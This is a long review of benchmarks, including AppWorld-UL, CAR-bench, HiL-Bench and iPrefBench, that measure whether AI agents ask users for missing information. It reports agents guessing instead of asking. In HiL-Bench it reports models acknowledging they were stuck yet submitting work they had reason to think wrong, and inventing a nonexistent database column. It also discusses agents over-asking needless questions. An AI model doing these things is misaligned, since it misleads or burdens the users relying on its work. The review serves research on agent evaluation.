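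These labels affect how to read later work. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) describes ToolSandbox as a test of missing tools but not of missing parameters. That is accurate, but *CAR-bench* uses "missing parameter" to mean a slot deleted from the tool's schema, while the Berkeley leaderboard uses it to mean a value that the user left out. Similarly, the small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on When2Call improved on ToolSandbox's insufficient-information tasks by recognising impossible tasks, which doesn't show that it asked for missing values more often.

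ToolSandbox's overall score is an even weaker measure of asking. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, told models not to give up or give a final answer until they had tried the available tools. This instruction raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from 0.579 to 0.645.

### Turning a complete task into one that needs the user

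AppWorld-UL tests asking more directly. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, started from AppWorld, an existing test in which agents work with simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify. An agent could finish the original tasks alone. The researchers altered them by hand, at about six hours per alteration, so that it had to consult the user. Their example of a shirt return works like this:

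1. The original instruction is to return the Nike shirt purchased on 15 January.
2. The researchers cut this down to "return the shirt I bought last week".
3. They make sure that the simulated shop account contains several shirts from that week.
4. They put the removed fact, that the user means the Nike shirt, into a list of questions and answers that only the simulated user can see.

The third step creates the gap. If the account held only one shirt from that week, the agent could look it up without asking. An agent therefore has to search the order history before it can know that it needs to ask, since it can't tell this from the tool's schema.

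When the agent finishes, software compares the apps' databases before and after the task to check that the agent made the expected changes and no others. Chen and colleagues also wrote a reference solution for each task, which receives the stored answers and must pass the same checks. This confirms that an agent can complete the task if it gets the right answers.

The test has 516 tasks. In 102 of them, the request is underspecified, like the shirt return. In another 102, the request is infeasible as it stands, for example because an email address doesn't exist, and the user can supply an alternative. A further 102 require the agent to ask for confirmation. In one of these, the user wants the agent to check back if a brother's payment doesn't match the price of the things he asked for. The remaining 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems.

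### How the user decides what to answer

GPT-5.5 plays the user. It receives the instruction, the conversation so far and the list of questions and answers. Before replying, it has to write down which entry, if any, matches the agent's question. If it finds a match, it paraphrases the stored answer. Otherwise it tells the agent to decide for itself, ask something else or give more details.

The simulated user matches the agent's question to a stored one by meaning, which makes it more flexible than NoisyToolBench's. In an example from its prompt, the stored question is about there being only one white T-shirt available in the right size. The agent says that the shop doesn't have two and asks how to proceed. The simulated user treats this as the same problem and lists the other colours it would accept.

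The written matches are also used to calculate question recall and question precision. Suppose the agent in the shirt example asks which shirt to return and then whether the user wants an email receipt. The first question matches the only entry on the list and the second matches nothing, so recall is 1/1 and precision is 1/2.

To succeed at a task, an agent must pass the database checks and ask every question on the list. An agent that returns the Nike shirt without asking fails, even though that was the right shirt. Precision doesn't affect success. Chen and colleagues explain that a task may have several valid solutions, so an agent can have good reason to ask something that isn't on the list.

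### What agents asked and what they achieved

The researchers tested each model both as a code-writing agent, which writes short programs that call the apps, and as a function-calling agent, which uses ordinary tool calls. Recall and precision in this table are for the underspecified tasks only.

| Model and agent type | Question recall | Question precision | Success, all 516 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
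| Claude Opus 4.7, code-writing | 61.8% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, function-calling | 52.9% | 46.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.5, code-writing | 51.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.5, function-calling | 37.3% | 31.7% | 24.2% |

Opus 4.7 as a code-writing agent had the highest success rate of any agent in the test, but it failed to ask the expected question on 38% of underspecified tasks. It did so even though its prompt included an instruction to ask whenever it found several ways to complete a task and couldn't tell which was right, with the example of a user who wants Nike shoes when the shop sells several pairs. Agents without such instructions might ask less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

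The published precision figures probably understate how relevant the agents' questions were. Each underspecified task has one expected question, and the percentages fit an average over all 102 tasks in which a task without any questions counts as zero. If Chen and colleagues calculated them that way, asking no questions lowers precision as well as recall. On tasks where the agent asked the expected question, average precision would be between 78% and 87% for the four agents in the table. These agents seldom added many needless questions to the expected one, and their main fault was failing to ask it.

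Agents also failed some tasks after asking the right question. The code-writing Opus agent succeeded on 50.0% of underspecified tasks, or about four in five of those where it asked the right question. The function-calling version succeeded on 33.3%, or about three in five of those where it asked the right question. Some agents received the user's answer and then stopped following an earlier requirement, or asked several questions at once and mixed up the replies.

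The two agent types also had different prompts, so the gap between them may not come only from how they call the apps. In the published excerpts, the code-writing agent's worked example includes a question about which of three Spotify libraries the user means. The only question in the function-calling agent's example is about a failed login, and its prompt includes a warning to avoid unnecessary requests. That warning is probably about tool calls, but a model could apply it to questions too.

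A few of the expected questions are debatable. In one underspecified task, the user wants the agent to apply the better of two discount codes, but the researchers made the discounts equal. The agent is expected to report this, and the user then provides a third code. An agent could reasonably apply either of the first two codes instead, but it would then fail the task.

### With the answers, and without them

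To find out how much of the difficulty comes from having to ask, Chen and colleagues reran the code-writing GPT-5.5 agent with all the hidden facts in its prompt. Its overall success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, and its success rate on underspecified tasks rose from 38.2% to 83.3%. It scored 85.3% on the original AppWorld tasks, which have no missing information.

In a third run, the user refused to give any information. The success rate fell to 12.8% overall and 24.5% on underspecified tasks, which the agent had to attempt without the missing fact. Some of its successes on those tasks must be luck. In one task, for example, the user wants to attach a workout note to an email and has two such notes, so a guess is right half the time.

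Each task comes in three versions with different details, so we can check whether the successes were luck. An agent that could infer the missing fact should usually complete all three versions. GPT-5.5 did so in only one of the 34 underspecified scenarios. If it had an independent 24.5% chance of completing each version, we would expect it to complete all three in about 0.5 scenarios, so guessing explains the result well.

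Lucky guesses also make the normal run harder to compare with the other two, because only the normal run counts a correct result as a failure if the model didn't ask the expected question. GPT-5.5 failed to ask on 49% of underspecified tasks in that run. If it guessed right on a quarter of those, the stricter rule would account for about 12 points of the 45-point rise, and having the facts would account for the other 33 or so.

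### CAR-bench: look it up before asking

AppWorld-UL doesn't lower an agent's success rate for asking about something it could have found out for itself, but CAR-bench does. Kirmayr and colleagues, two of whom work at BMW, built CAR-bench around a simulated voice assistant for a car, where a driver has good reason to dislike needless questions. The assistant has 58 tools for navigation, charging, climate control and other functions.

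Of its 240 tasks, 50 contain a gap that the assistant has to resolve. One complete request is to change the destination to Paris by the fastest route. The researchers remove "fastest" and put the fact in one of two places:

| Where the fact is | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Only the simulated driver knows it | Present the routes and ask which one to take |
| The driver's stored preferences say "always wants the fastest route" | Look up the preference and use it |

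The assistant's prompt lists what it should go by, in order of priority: fixed rules, what the driver explicitly said, stored preferences, defaults, and the state of the car. If only one window is open, for instance, the assistant can follow "close the window" without asking which one. It should ask only if two or more valid options remain, and in that case it must not pick the one it thinks best.

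For gaps of the second kind, CAR-bench's simulated driver knows which fact the assistant should look up. If the assistant asks the driver for that fact, the driver flags an error and the assistant fails the task. The assistant may still announce its choice or ask the driver to confirm it.

In one failure, a driver says "Turn on the fan." GPT-5 looks for a stored preference, finds none and sets the fan to level 1. The prompt clearly states a rule that required it to ask for a level instead, and GPT-5 had already followed the harder part of that rule by checking the preferences first. Many drivers would prefer the guess, since they can turn the fan up in a second, so the result partly measures obedience to a strict rule.

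Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times to see whether the models were consistent. These are the results on the 50 tasks with a gap:

| Model | Average run | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 tasks in all three runs, failed 16 in all three, and had mixed results on the other 16. This is more consistent than we would expect if all the tasks were equally hard and each run were independent. In that case, a model with a 46% success rate would solve only about 5 of the 50 tasks all three times. For the 16 tasks with mixed results, a single run would give a misleading picture of whether the model can handle the missing information.

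Kirmayr and colleagues analyzed GPT-5's inconsistent results and attributed about 90% of its failures on these tasks to acting too early. This category includes both guessing and asking the driver before looking for the answer. They don't report the two kinds of gap separately, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 asked too little or too much.

### PersonaCUABench: a user who fills in the blanks

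The simulated users in PersonaCUABench, the test of browser agents, have much more freedom. Li and colleagues give each one a personal profile and the full original instruction to put in its own words. They prompt it to answer the agent's questions from the original instruction where it can, and otherwise to answer as the person in the profile plausibly would.

Agents rarely asked questions on information tasks, in which they search live websites and report back. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and each of the other seven models in less than 5%. Some of the requests left nothing out, so these figures don't measure question recall. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both asked in about half of the action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay, but those questions were often requests for permission. Across all nine models, agents asked in 78% of the action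 tasks where the user had said they wanted to review the result first, and in 16% of those where the user told the agent to act.

Of the agents' 609 questions, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 24% were about one the user had omitted, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. The 53% may not all be over-asking, since a request to confirm a stated detail before booking would also count. The split is also uncertain because GPT-5.6-terra, the model that played the users, labelled the questions. Two people checked a sample of its judgments on whether a user had mentioned a requirement, and they agreed with it 88% and 85% of the time. But GPT-5.6-terra labelled most requirements as mentioned, so much of that agreement could be chance.

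The simulated user's answers are a bigger problem. In 78% of them, the simulated user added details absent from the task, and in 9% it contradicted the task. The agents completed an average of 14% of the requirements in cases with a contradictory answer, compared with 29% in the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent that received the original instruction asked nothing and passed.

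Most of the additions follow from the prompt. They are also somewhat realistic, because a real person asked about budget will name a figure whether or not a researcher wrote one down. But the scoring is still based on the original instruction, so an agent that asks a good question and then tries to meet the new requirement in the answer can get a lower score.

The experiment that forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question therefore shows only that asking this simulated user doesn't improve results under this scoring method. It is weak evidence about what would happen if the model asked a person who knows what they want.

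### How far to trust a simulated user

The four tests differ in how much the user may say, and their designers checked it in different ways.

| Test | What the user does when its information doesn't cover a question | What the designers found |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Should stay within a stated limit on what it knows | Errors in about 8% of conversations |
| AppWorld-UL | Tells the agent to decide, ask something else or give more details | 4 of 312 replies wrong |
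| CAR-bench | Should treat the information as unknown, and can end the conversation | Errors in 2.8% of runs on tasks with a gap |
| PersonaCUABench | Gives a plausible answer | 78% of answers add details, 9% contradict the task |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. A conversation has several replies, so an error rate per conversation will usually be higher than one per reply. Kirmayr and colleagues also looked for simulated-user errors only in GPT-5's failed runs, so they would have missed any case where the simulated user's mistake helped the agent pass.

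Small error rates in the simulated user can also have large effects. If a task counts as solved only when the agent succeeds in every run, a single user error can make the agent fail it. In five runs of the 50 CAR-bench tasks with a gap, the simulated driver made only seven errors. But those errors were the only reason that GPT-5 did not solve four of the tasks in all five runs, which lowered its score on this measure by 8 percentage points.

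The choice of model to play the user also matters. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's success rate was 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues regard this variation as minimal, and some of it may be variation between runs. But the range of about five percentage points is not much smaller than Opus 4.7's seven-point lead over GPT-5.5.

AppWorld-UL's restricted user is the most reliable of the four for testing whether an agent asks for a particular missing fact, because the researchers know what the agent needs and the user has little room to invent anything. It is less suitable for judging other questions. A real customer asked "Do you want a refund or a different size?" would normally just answer, but this user may tell the agent to decide for itself. An agent that asks sensible but unexpected questions will therefore look worse than it would with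 a person.

A simulated user with more freedom to answer could work if the scoring took its answers into account. One option is to record each new detail the user gives and add it to the requirements before grading. A simpler option is to let the user say "I don't mind" about anything the task leaves open, as many people would.

Neither change would make the simulated user's messages realistic. Li and colleagues cite *Mind the sim2real gap in user simulation for agentic tasks* (2026), in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in an existing test. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. If that holds generally, agents face more gaps in real use than with simulated users who write their own requests. The opening requests in AppWorld-UL avoid this problem because the researchers wrote them, but GPT-5.5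 writes the replies, and real replies may be shorter and harder to interpret.

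## HiL-Bench: gaps that appear only after work has begun

In AppWorld-UL's shirt task, an agent has to search the customer's orders before it can know that the request fits several shirts. HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, applies this idea to longer technical work. Each task has three to five gaps, and most of them appear only as the agent explores.

One task requires a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database. The agent can't tell from the request alone whether it needs to ask what "quick" means, because the database might have a column that marks quick stops, or the business notes that come with it might define them. The agent has to look, and in this task it finds no time limit for a quick stop in either place, so a question is justified. Asking the same question before looking could have been over-asking.

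To test how much exploring matters, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and a way to ask questions, but no way to inspect the database or the notes. Its question recall fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, since both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

This is good evidence that an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of these gaps, but weaker evidence that nobody could see them in the request. "Quick", for example, is vague even before anyone opens the database, so Claude could have asked about it straight away. Claude may also have asked questions that were too general to get an answer.

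### Rules for a valid gap

HiL-Bench uses 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve changes to real software projects, and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which the agent turns a question into a database query. Specialists edited the requests, and often the code, data or notes as well, to create 1,131 gaps.

| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The request is about "overcrowded" schools, and nothing defines the word |
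| Ambiguous request | 36% | "Early days of the platform" could mean almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | Patients must be both middle-aged and geriatric |

Each gap had to meet seven rules:

1. It could plausibly arise in real work.
2. The result is wrong or unusable if the agent doesn't resolve it.
3. It has one exact answer.
4. The agent can't find the answer by guessing or by a long search.
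5. The answer to one gap doesn't reveal the answer to another.
6. The answer appears nowhere in the material the agent can see.
7. It grows out of the original task instead of adding an odd new requirement.

The fourth rule excludes common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection, because an experienced developer would guess them. Trinh and colleagues also ran models on every task. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the missing information.

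These rules nearly remove the lucky guesses that complicated AppWorld-UL's results. But they also make the tasks unlike most ordinary work, where many gaps have a sensible default and many requests have no gap. Every HiL-Bench task needs several questions, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would ask questions even when nothing is missing.

### The ask_human tool and Ask-F1

The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, whose only parameter is the question. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with a description of each gap and some sample phrasings. If the question matches a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". A very broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one.

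In a sample of questions labelled by people, Llama recognised 91% of the valid ones. If its errors were independent, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four gaps would get all four answers only about 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would still lower its precision.

The main measure of asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of question precision and question recall. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions in a task with five gaps and covers four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%, whereas a simple average would be 44%. One small loophole is that an agent could raise its precision by asking about the same gap again in other words, because precision counts every question that matches a gap.

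### What models solved when they had to ask

The system prompt tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve themselves. In the table, a task counts as solved if the model got it right in at least one of three runs.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Question recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
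|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
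| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Success rates fall by more than the share of gaps that models fail to ask about, because one missed gap is enough to spoil a task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap in a database task with four gaps, it would ask about all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs for 36% of tasks. Its actual success rate was 39.3%, close to this estimate. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 less than 1%, but its actual rate was 17.3%, so it probably concentrated its questions on certain tasks.

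All four models had recall below 40% on the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in code with the usual choice because they know so many common programming patterns, whereas they can more easily recognise that a term specific to one database is undefined. Claude asked slightly more questions per coding task (4.7) than per database task (4.5), but only about a quarter of its coding questions matched a gap, so reluctance to ask can't fully explain the low recall.

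### How the models failed

HiL-Bench used another language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. The GPT models mostly acted on a false belief with no sign of doubt. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column named economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", although the business notes stated that this column did not exist in the live database. Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer.

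Claude more often recognised that it was stuck. Trinh and colleagues call a run an "alignment failure" if the agent pursues the wrong goal, invents something to fill a gap, or submits work it has reason to think is wrong. In 45% of Claude's alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

That figure comes from 20 database runs in which Claude did not have the ask_human tool. In those nine cases it had nobody to ask, so the strongest criticism is that it should have reported the problem instead of submitting. When Claude did have the tool, the share was 40%, or eight runs out of 20. These eight cases are more worrying because Claude could have asked, and they fit the earlier evidence that a model can notice a gap and still not ask.

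### Rewarding useful questions

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, a short summary of the research, describe the failure to seek help as a training problem, not a capability problem. To test this, the team trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with reinforcement learning. Rewarding Ask-F1 directly would have given the model a single number at the end of a long run, with little indication of which questions had earned it. They therefore split the reward into parts:

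- +0.3 for each question that matches a gap
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a gap already resolved
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the model asked about

In a task with four gaps, a model that asked about three and also asked two useless questions would earn 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. A model that asked nothing would earn zero.

This reward penalizes needless questions only lightly. With four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for the extra coverage, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap (0.1 ÷ 0.65). Most users would want better odds before being interrupted. The reward also does not depend on whether the model solves the task, so any rise in solved tasks is an indirect effect of training the model to ask.

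The team trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Trinh and colleagues report these results:

| Tested on | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other kind of task | Ask-F1 after training on the same kind | Solved, before → after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% → 24% |
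| Coding tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% → 7% |

Precision and recall both rose on the kind of task the model had trained on, so it was not simply asking more questions. The model also solved about four more of the 30 database test tasks and about two more of the 30 coding test tasks, but these gains could be luck. The Ask-F1 scores are somewhat more reliable because they are based on more than 100 gaps in each kind of task.

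Training on one kind of task also raised Ask-F1 on the other. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. A simpler explanation is also possible. Both kinds of task use the same ask_human tool, the same form of reply and the same number of gaps, so a model could do better on both just by learning that someone is available and that every task needs several questions.

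HiL-Bench has no tasks with complete information, where a model should ask no questions. Such tasks would help to separate these explanations. Over-caution is a real risk, as it was for the small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on When2Call.

### Coding products and newer models

The main HiL-Bench results come from models running in SWE-Agent, a research program. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in software that developers use, including Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, Claude Code solved 3% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and Codex solved 7%. Both products have a tool for asking the user but rarely used it. Some of the products strongly discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code, so the low scores reflect the products' rules as well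 as the models' judgment.

The team then added detailed guidance on when and how to ask, a stronger system prompt, and a copy of the ask_human tool. Codex rose to 53% and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex responded most to an instruction that it must ask or fail the task, while Claude Code benefited more from a rule against inferring answers from existing code.

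That rule has no downside in HiL-Bench, where the code, by design, never contains the answer. In an ordinary project the code often does contain it, so a developer who copied the rule would probably get many needless questions.

Newer models do far better on the benchmark. On Trinh and colleagues' public leaderboard, which also uses SWE-Agent, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7% in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so leaderboard scores are comparable only with one another. The best leaderboard score has still roughly doubled since Opus 4.6.

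A model needs every missing answer to complete a task, so these models must be asking about many more of the gaps. By the rough calculation used above for Opus 4.6, a success rate of 77% would require a recall of nearly 80%. The ranking shows only one score per model, so precision is unknown, and a model could have reached the same success rate with many wasted questions. Developers could also have trained on the 200 of 300 tasks that Scale AI has published.

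### What a late answer is worth

A gap that appears during the work raises the question of how long an agent can wait before asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026) tested this on 84 tasks with missing information, drawn from three benchmarks of general tool use, office work and code repair. The researchers switched off the tool for asking questions, so that the agent couldn't choose when to ask, and had the user volunteer the missing detail partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

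The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full information. In one further condition the model had the detail from the start, and in another it never received it. The table gives the share of cases solved in at least one of three runs when the missing detail was the goal (what the user wants produced) or the input (where the data are).

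| Tasks and missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, models did almost as well when they learned the goal early as when they knew it from the start, but learning it late did not help. One task was to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table format, but the models defaulted to JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. When told 10% of the way through, they produced CSV. When told halfway through, two of the three models had to discard several steps, and by 90% all three had already finished in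 the wrong format.

Information about a missing input lost its value more gradually. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by looking through the database, so the user's answer mainly saves some searching.

The paper's abstract goes further and claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The detailed results support this only in a few small groups. The clearest is the input row for tool use, where agents scored 25% when the answer came at the latest point and 33% when they got no answer, a difference of about two cases in 28. In code repair, even an answer 90% of the way through the task was better than none, perhaps because an agent can go back and edit a file.

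All of these figures come from small samples. The fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five cases out of 18, and each case pairs one task with one model, so several cases share the same task. The agents solved so few of the office tasks, even with full information, that timing made little visible difference.

Late answers also wasted work. The researchers counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the message arrived but didn't take it when it had full information. In office tasks, the share of wasted actions rose from zero when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. In code repair, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits, since the agent learned something useful from some of the extra actions.

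In the 300 sessions where models could decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. The delay may have done little harm, because these sessions used the office tasks, where an early answer had shown no clear advantage. In the tool-use tasks, that would be too late to ask about a missing goal. The prompt warned that the task might be missing critical information and told the models to use the tool to ask for it, yet Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper's description of GPT-5.2 as an over-clarifier is hard to justify, because every task had something missing and the model asked nothing in almost half of its sessions.

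The timing results seem to favour asking at once, but in HiL-Bench an agent that asks before reading the database or files misses most of the gaps. The two results are compatible if the agent reads first, which doesn't commit it to anything, and asks when it finds a gap, before it produces anything that depends on the answer.

### How often deployed coding agents ask

Two studies from 2026 measured how often Claude Code stops to ask in real use, and their results conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, the study found that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is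 one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code, which asked a question in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the question rate they measured was so far below Anthropic's figure.

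Part of the difference is that the 16.4% covers only the hardest tasks. The studies also seem to count different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, and a count of those calls would miss questions the agent types at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic had Claude judge from the sessions why the agent had stopped, which could include such questions. The users also differ, because SWE-chat covers early adopters of a new logging tool who work on public code, and about 16% of its sessions come from the project of the company that makes the tool.

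Most stops in Anthropic's data had little to do with missing values. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases, to get missing passwords or access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%.

Neither study shows whether Claude Code asks too little, because neither counted the turns in which something was missing. A rate of 3% could be right if most messages are clear, and many turns are short, with a median of about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. But users in SWE-chat corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in roughly 46% of their messages, although many of those complaints were probably about plain mistakes. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context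 or corrections. Claude could presumably have obtained some of that context by asking a well-timed question.

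## iPrefBench: when the missing detail is in the user's history

An assistant that can read a person's past orders, bookings and messages can fill many gaps without asking. But a history records only what the person has done, and some details depend on what they want this time, so the assistant has to work out both what is missing and where to find it.

Suppose someone tells a phone assistant, "Book my usual restaurant for tomorrow at 7:30." The request leaves out the restaurant's name and the number of guests. Past reservations show that the usual restaurant is Harborline Seafood, so the assistant should infer the name. The number of guests depends on tomorrow's plans, so the assistant should ask, "For how many people?" Asking which restaurant would be over-asking, and booking for two without any sign of who is coming would be guessing.

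### Labelling each detail by its source

That example is adapted from iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues, a team mostly from Apple, published in October 2026. It has 130 requests for a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps. The phone belongs to a fictional user, Jordan Avery, and the agent receives a log of 3,051 past events, such as payments, workouts and messages. The agent can also question a simulated user, which answers only what the agent asks.

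The researchers labeled each missing detail "inferable" if the log clearly supported a value for it and "ask-only" if the log couldn't settle it. When the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed, reviewers changed the log until it supported one answer. They also tried to give ask-only details values that differed from the app's defaults, so that an agent couldn't succeed by leaving a field unchanged.

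Real histories are less tidy, and many details would fall between the two labels. In one task, the user wants a Japanese restaurant. The past bookings that Ning and colleagues quote are all for two people, but the correct booking is for three. Many people would forgive an assistant that booked for two and said so, provided they could change the booking.

Question recall here covers only the details that the agent must ask the user for. Question precision drops when the agent asks for something in the log, something irrelevant, or the same thing twice. To complete a task, the agent must carry out every operation and get every detail right.

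| Model | Question recall | Question precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.9% | 77.1% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.7% | 60.4% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.6% | 70.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |

Even the best model asked about only 44% of the details it could get only by asking. The prompt had told all seven models to ask rather than guess when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it from the information they had about the user. They asked few questions, and a fair number of those were unnecessary, with precision between 60% and 77%.

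Some guesses were right. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of the ask-only details but satisfied 39.3% of the criteria that depended on them. The two figures use slightly different averages, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. Recall is therefore a better measure than success rate of whether an agent knows when to ask.

### More history, fewer questions

Ning and colleagues also varied how much of the log the agent could see. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full log brought no further improvement. With more history, the model's questions became more precise, but it asked fewer of the ones it needed to ask. Its recall on ask-only details fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

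Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning suggests why. Here too, the model often noticed the gap and considered asking, but then justified a guess or read too much into the user's past behaviour. In other cases, the agent didn't recognise that there was a choice. When the user wanted a round trip but gave no dates, for example, one agent accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

To get agents to ask more questions, the researchers added a clarification phase. Before using the phone, the agent had to read the request and the log, list the details it couldn't determine from the log, and write a question about each.

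| Model | Messages to the user per task | Question recall | Question precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 → 1.37 | 25.7% → 85.0% | 60.4% → 42.5% | 39.2% → 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.21 → 0.84 | 21.2% → 69.0% | 70.6% → 60.9% | 26.2% → 35.4% |

The percentages match a total of 113 ask-only details, so the additional useful questions can be compared with the needless ones. Sonnet asked about 67 more of these details and made 111 more needless requests, or about 1.7 for each useful one. Qwen asked about 54 more and made 40 more needless requests, or about 0.7 for each useful one. Sonnet ended up averaging one needless request per task and completed 19 more of the 130 tasks. Many people would accept a needless request before a booking they couldn't cancel, but not every time they started a workout.

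Asking at the start worked better here than in HiL-Bench, where most gaps appear only during the work. The iPrefBench agent has the whole log before it begins, so it can check most details in advance.

### MemU-Bench: details the user has forgotten

Sometimes the user can't answer the question either. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) tested phone agents on 118 requests such as "Call the repairman my friend told me about via phone app." The user no longer remembers the number, but it appeared earlier in the phone's activity, so the agent has to find it in long records of screenshots and taps.

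The researchers compared four set-ups for Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No history and nobody to ask | 13.6% |
| A summary of the history | 35.6% |
| No history, but a user who gave hints | 39.0% |
| AppMem, a more structured memory of the history | 52.5% |

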